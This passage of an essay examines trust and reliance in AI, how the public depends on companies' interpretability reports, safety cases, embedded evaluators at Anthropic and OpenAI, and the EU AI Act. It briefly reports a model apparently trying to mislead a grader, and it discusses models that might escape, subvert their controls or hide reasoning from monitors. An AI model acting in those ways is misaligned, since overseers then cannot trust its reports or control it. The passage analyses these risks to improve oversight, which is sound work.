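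*When AI Persuades* (2026) tested explanations written to make wrong answers convincing. People who based their trust on the explanation gave almost the same trust scores whether it was honest or misleading, so their scores contained little information about whether they should have trusted the answer.

Trust can also fall without any improvement in judgement. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people identified dog breeds with help from an AI. When the AI displayed its certainty, people trusted and followed it less, but their accuracy did not clearly change.

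Accuracy is an imperfect measure of judgement, since people can raise it just by following a good AI more often. This could explain part of the small average gain from explanations. An average near zero could also result from people responding better to right advice but worse to wrong advice. Meta-analyses of accuracy can't separate these possibilities, so the evidence that reported trust conflicts with judgement comes mainly from individual experiments that recorded responses to right and wrong advice separately.

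### What a questionnaire about trust would have to ask

Atf and Lewis define trust in terms of confidence and predictability and set aside the emotional side of trust between people. On most philosophical accounts, such confidence supports reliance but isn't trust.

Some questionnaires are broader. The scale that Warren and colleagues used comes from research on online shopping, and its original form also includes questions about benevolence and integrity. Those questions make sense for a shop because people run it. But someone who agrees that an AI acts in her interest may mean that the software cares about her, that the company does, or only that the advice is usually good for her.

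Atf and Lewis mention a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated its detailed account of the calculations, but that account had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit. A question about confidence in the tool would not have revealed that their trust was in its makers.

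A questionnaire about trust in the philosophers' sense would have to ask what people expect from whom, and how they would regard a failure. For the X-ray software, it might include these questions:

- If the software missed a serious illness, would you feel betrayed or only disappointed? If betrayed, by the software, its developer or the hospital?
- Do you think the developer would fix a fault that was harmful to patients but that nobody else was likely to notice?
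- Has anyone made a commitment to you about how well the software works, and are you counting on them to keep it?
- The last time you used it, did you wonder whether it was right?

The answers would mean more from doctors and patients than from most experiment participants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 papers, and in 20 of them the participants were lay people or paid online workers. Baier thought that accepting vulnerability was the core of trust, and someone who stands to lose only a small bonus accepts little vulnerability.

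The last question on the list, about Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, may change the attitude it is meant to measure, because a doctor who has stopped wondering whether the software is right may start again when asked about it. The hospital could instead record how often she opens the original scan before she signs a report. But she might skip the scan because she is short of time, or open it because she knows the hospital is keeping track.

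## Relying on the people who report the findings

The Vienna residents who trusted a carbon calculator because of who they thought had made it were not necessarily careless. Few people can check a tool's calculations, and hardly anyone outside Anthropic can check a claim about the inside of Claude. Most people learn of such findings from system cards, papers and news reports. Philosophers call this kind of evidence, which rests on someone else's word, testimony. John Hardwig argued in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that scientists are in much the same position, because nobody on a large project can check all of its data. They need reason to think their colleagues are honest as well as competent.

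### From the model to the public

Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview may have tried to mislead a grader came from an activation that a natural language autoencoder turned into text. Researchers interpreted the text, and the company published their account. The researchers relied on the autoencoder, and readers rely on the researchers and the company as well.

| Who depends on whom or what | What can go wrong | Reliance or trust |
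|---|---|---|
| A researcher on the tool | It describes a thought the model never had | Reliance |
| A company on its researchers | They report a striking result and leave out a failed control | Trust |
| An outside assessor on the company | It withholds the records that matter | Trust, except where the assessor can check |
| The public on the company | It publishes good results and holds back bad ones | Trust |
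| The public on the assessor | Friendship, or fear of losing access, softens the report | Trust |

The people in this chain can make commitments, so on Hawley's account they can betray those who count on them, whereas the tool can only fail. Better tools help only with the problem in the top row. Suppose an audit detects a share $d$ of faulty models, but the company announces a clean result after a share $s$ of its alarms. The detection rate that matters to the public is then

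$$d_{\text{public}} = d\,(1 - s)$$

In the invented example above, a clean result from an audit with a 95% detection rate lowered the estimated chance of a fault from 5% to 0.3%. If the company hides one alarm in five, the public detection rate falls to 76%, and a clean announcement leaves a 1.4% chance of a fault. Even a tool that caught every fault would give the public a detection rate of only 80%. Research on models can improve $d$, but evidence about $s$ has to come from how the company behaves.

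### How outsiders can judge experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a lay person can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Agreement counts for little if the other experts would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. Five news reports based on the same system card are hardly stronger evidence than one. Track records are more useful, because people can often check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

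People often use cues such as a familiar name or a recommendation as shortcuts for judging technology, especially when they lack the time or ability to look more closely, according to *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022). Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry use "expensive" cues, which cost a company something to provide and so make deception harder. Letting an assessor publish bad news, for example, could be a far more expensive cue than displaying the assessor's logo on a website.

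Liao and Sundar also separate trust in a model from trust in the company behind it, and note that users can't always separate such things. The distinction matters most when a company reports a fault. If the X-ray software's developer announces that the software reads some images poorly, a doctor has more reason to trust the developer's reports but less reason to rely on the software. She would be wrong to let the developer's honesty lead her to check the scans less.

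### Whether outsiders will accept internal evidence

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence alone is unlikely to convince many people, and that convincing evidence has to rest at some point on behaviour that many of them can understand. Suppose a tool accurately reports what a model expects its actions to lead to. The tool reports that a certain action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would do harm even after someone explains it. Redwood doubts that this would persuade the relevant people to do anything as drastic as withdrawing the model, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool. It expects the same reaction to a deception probe that becomes more active when researchers give the model a fake opportunity to escape.

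This argument is about what persuades people, and good evidence can fail to persuade. But outsiders would often be right to hesitate, because even a good audit can produce more false alarms than real ones, and outsiders can rarely tell whether researchers ran the follow-up experiments needed to tell the two apart.

Redwood still sees uses for internal evidence. It can help researchers find an input that makes the model plainly misbehave, provided they don't search so hard that any model would look bad. It can support one interpretation of behaviour that people have already seen, such as an attempt to sabotage research. Employees who find the evidence convincing can tighten their own controls. A company could also commit in advance to act on a certain kind of finding, perhaps in a binding contract, so that nobody would need persuading when it appeared.

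That last use depends on whether the company keeps its commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic abandoned its commitments to unilaterally slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whether or not the change was justified, outsiders have less reason to rely on a commitment a company can rewrite than on a contract someone else can enforce.

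One reply to Redwood is that if independent researchers could replicate a finding, the public would not have to take one company's word for it. But replication requires the model's weights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) recorded that Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of frontier models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published those of less advanced ones. It listed no published weights for Anthropic, although the company had given Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt employee-level access in 2024. Without such access, outsiders can repeat a method on an open model but cannot replicate a finding about Claude. The same method can give a different result on an open model, as it did on the open copy of Anthropic's auditing-game model.

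Open tools would at least let outsiders measure detection rates for themselves. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) go further and want developers to design models with separable parts and permanent logs, so that auditors, certifiers and insurers could repeat standard experiments on the internals. A regulator might then confirm that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination law. This is mainly a plan for future models, because Sengupta and colleagues accept that tools like activation patching don't yet scale to frontier systems. They also warn that "explanation theater", or compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence.

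Advance predictions are a better reply because people can check them without understanding the tool that produced them. For example, readings of Opus 4.6 suggested that its training data contained mismatched languages, and a search then found the examples. Researchers could publish such predictions before testing them. If a tool made 20 yes-or-no predictions and got 18 right, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing would be about 1 in 5,000.

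Redwood grants much of this in a footnote, saying that readings of malign reasoning could suffice if they also predicted the model's behaviour. So the reply refines Redwood's argument more than it refutes it. Checking readings against behaviour gives the tool a track record, which gives people some reason to act on readings they can't check, much as patients act on blood tests. But the cases nobody can check may differ from those in the record, for instance because the model is better at hiding what it is doing.

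### Interpretability in a safety case

Even a finding that everyone accepts doesn't by itself show that a system is safe enough to use. To show that, engineers in other industries write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

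An interpretability finding would usually support one claim within a larger case. If a company wanted to use an AI agent for its own coding work, part of the case might look like this:

- Claim: the agent's good behaviour does not depend on its recognising a test.
- Evidence: the agent misbehaves no more often when researchers suppress its recognition of tests.
- Argument: the suppression removed most of that recognition without otherwise changing the agent much, and the tests covered the kinds of sabotage that matter.

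The argument is the hardest of the three to supply, and the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not provide one. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for supporting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence alone, without arguing why that evidence is enough.

Their larger complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Many AI safety cases instead argue that a model is safe because its developer couldn't find a problem, which amounts to relying on a clean audit. In established practice, engineers start by identifying hazards and the events that could cause harm. They assess and control the risks, decide what level is acceptable, and keep revising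 the case until the system is retired. Without this process, a safety case may be only "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made.

Interpretability could contribute to this longer process. Training-data evidence could show early on whether a reward encourages deception, and researchers could examine a model's internals repeatedly during training. But these checks are useful only if someone has first worked out which faults would be dangerous. Greenblatt makes a different objection, that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

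### Assessors inside the companies

A safety case also needs a reader who can challenge it. Until recently, outside assessors had limited freedom to do so in public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. Assessors also often saw only the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

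In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

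OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each assessor's work, and two of the assessors have published their own accounts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

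| Assessor | Access | Publication and redaction | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and conversations with staff, much as Anthropic's risk teams have | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Possible through the internal tools, but not spelled out |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Checkpoints; no mention of activations |
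| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire's own platform for analysing models | Some findings as the work progresses | Yes |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms | Can sample from checkpoints; no mention of activations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, some internal tests, and safety case documents | Its own report, with nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions | No mention of weights or activations |

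Goodfire is the only one of the five whose stated job is to analyse internals, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for that work. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work. The assessors who report mainly to the public seem likely to work mostly from models' outputs, written reasoning and company records. This matters for Apollo's project, which will examine, among other claims, whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. That is hard to check from text alone if a model doesn't write that reasoning down.

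The OpenAI terms also restrict what the assessors can repeat. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Transluce can say which requests for access OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment for the work and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

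Critics think OpenAI has not done what it promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that assessors would get employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The pilot may therefore prove to be a slow start on keeping Altman's promise, but if the relationships do not deepen, people who relied on that promise will have a complaint against OpenAI that they could never have against a model.

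METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives some idea of what an assessor can add. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks there and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals, so readers knew how much of the conclusion they had to take on trust.

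The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings concern the pace of research rather than any model's internals, but a public summary of an interpretability finding could omit uncertainty in the same way.

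METR's willingness to disagree is some evidence of independence, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks it is not nearly enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would often have to withdraw. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This weakens Anthropic's comparison of the arrangement to examiners who work inside large banks, because a bank can't dismiss a regulator whose findings it dislikes.

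### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Law can replace some of this dependence on a company's goodwill with duties that a regulator can enforce. Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act cover high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must describe its accuracy, its limitations and any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

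Neither article yet applies to software like the hospital's X-ray reader. Under the Act's original timetable, both would apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the August 2026 date to as late as December 2027.

Neither article requires mechanistic evidence, and Article 13 is about the hospital's understanding rather than the patient's. The two requirements can also conflict. A display like the one in the used-car experiment, added to help doctors interpret the software's output, could worsen the automation bias that Article 14 is meant to limit. Checking this would require testing the display with doctors on cases that the software gets wrong.
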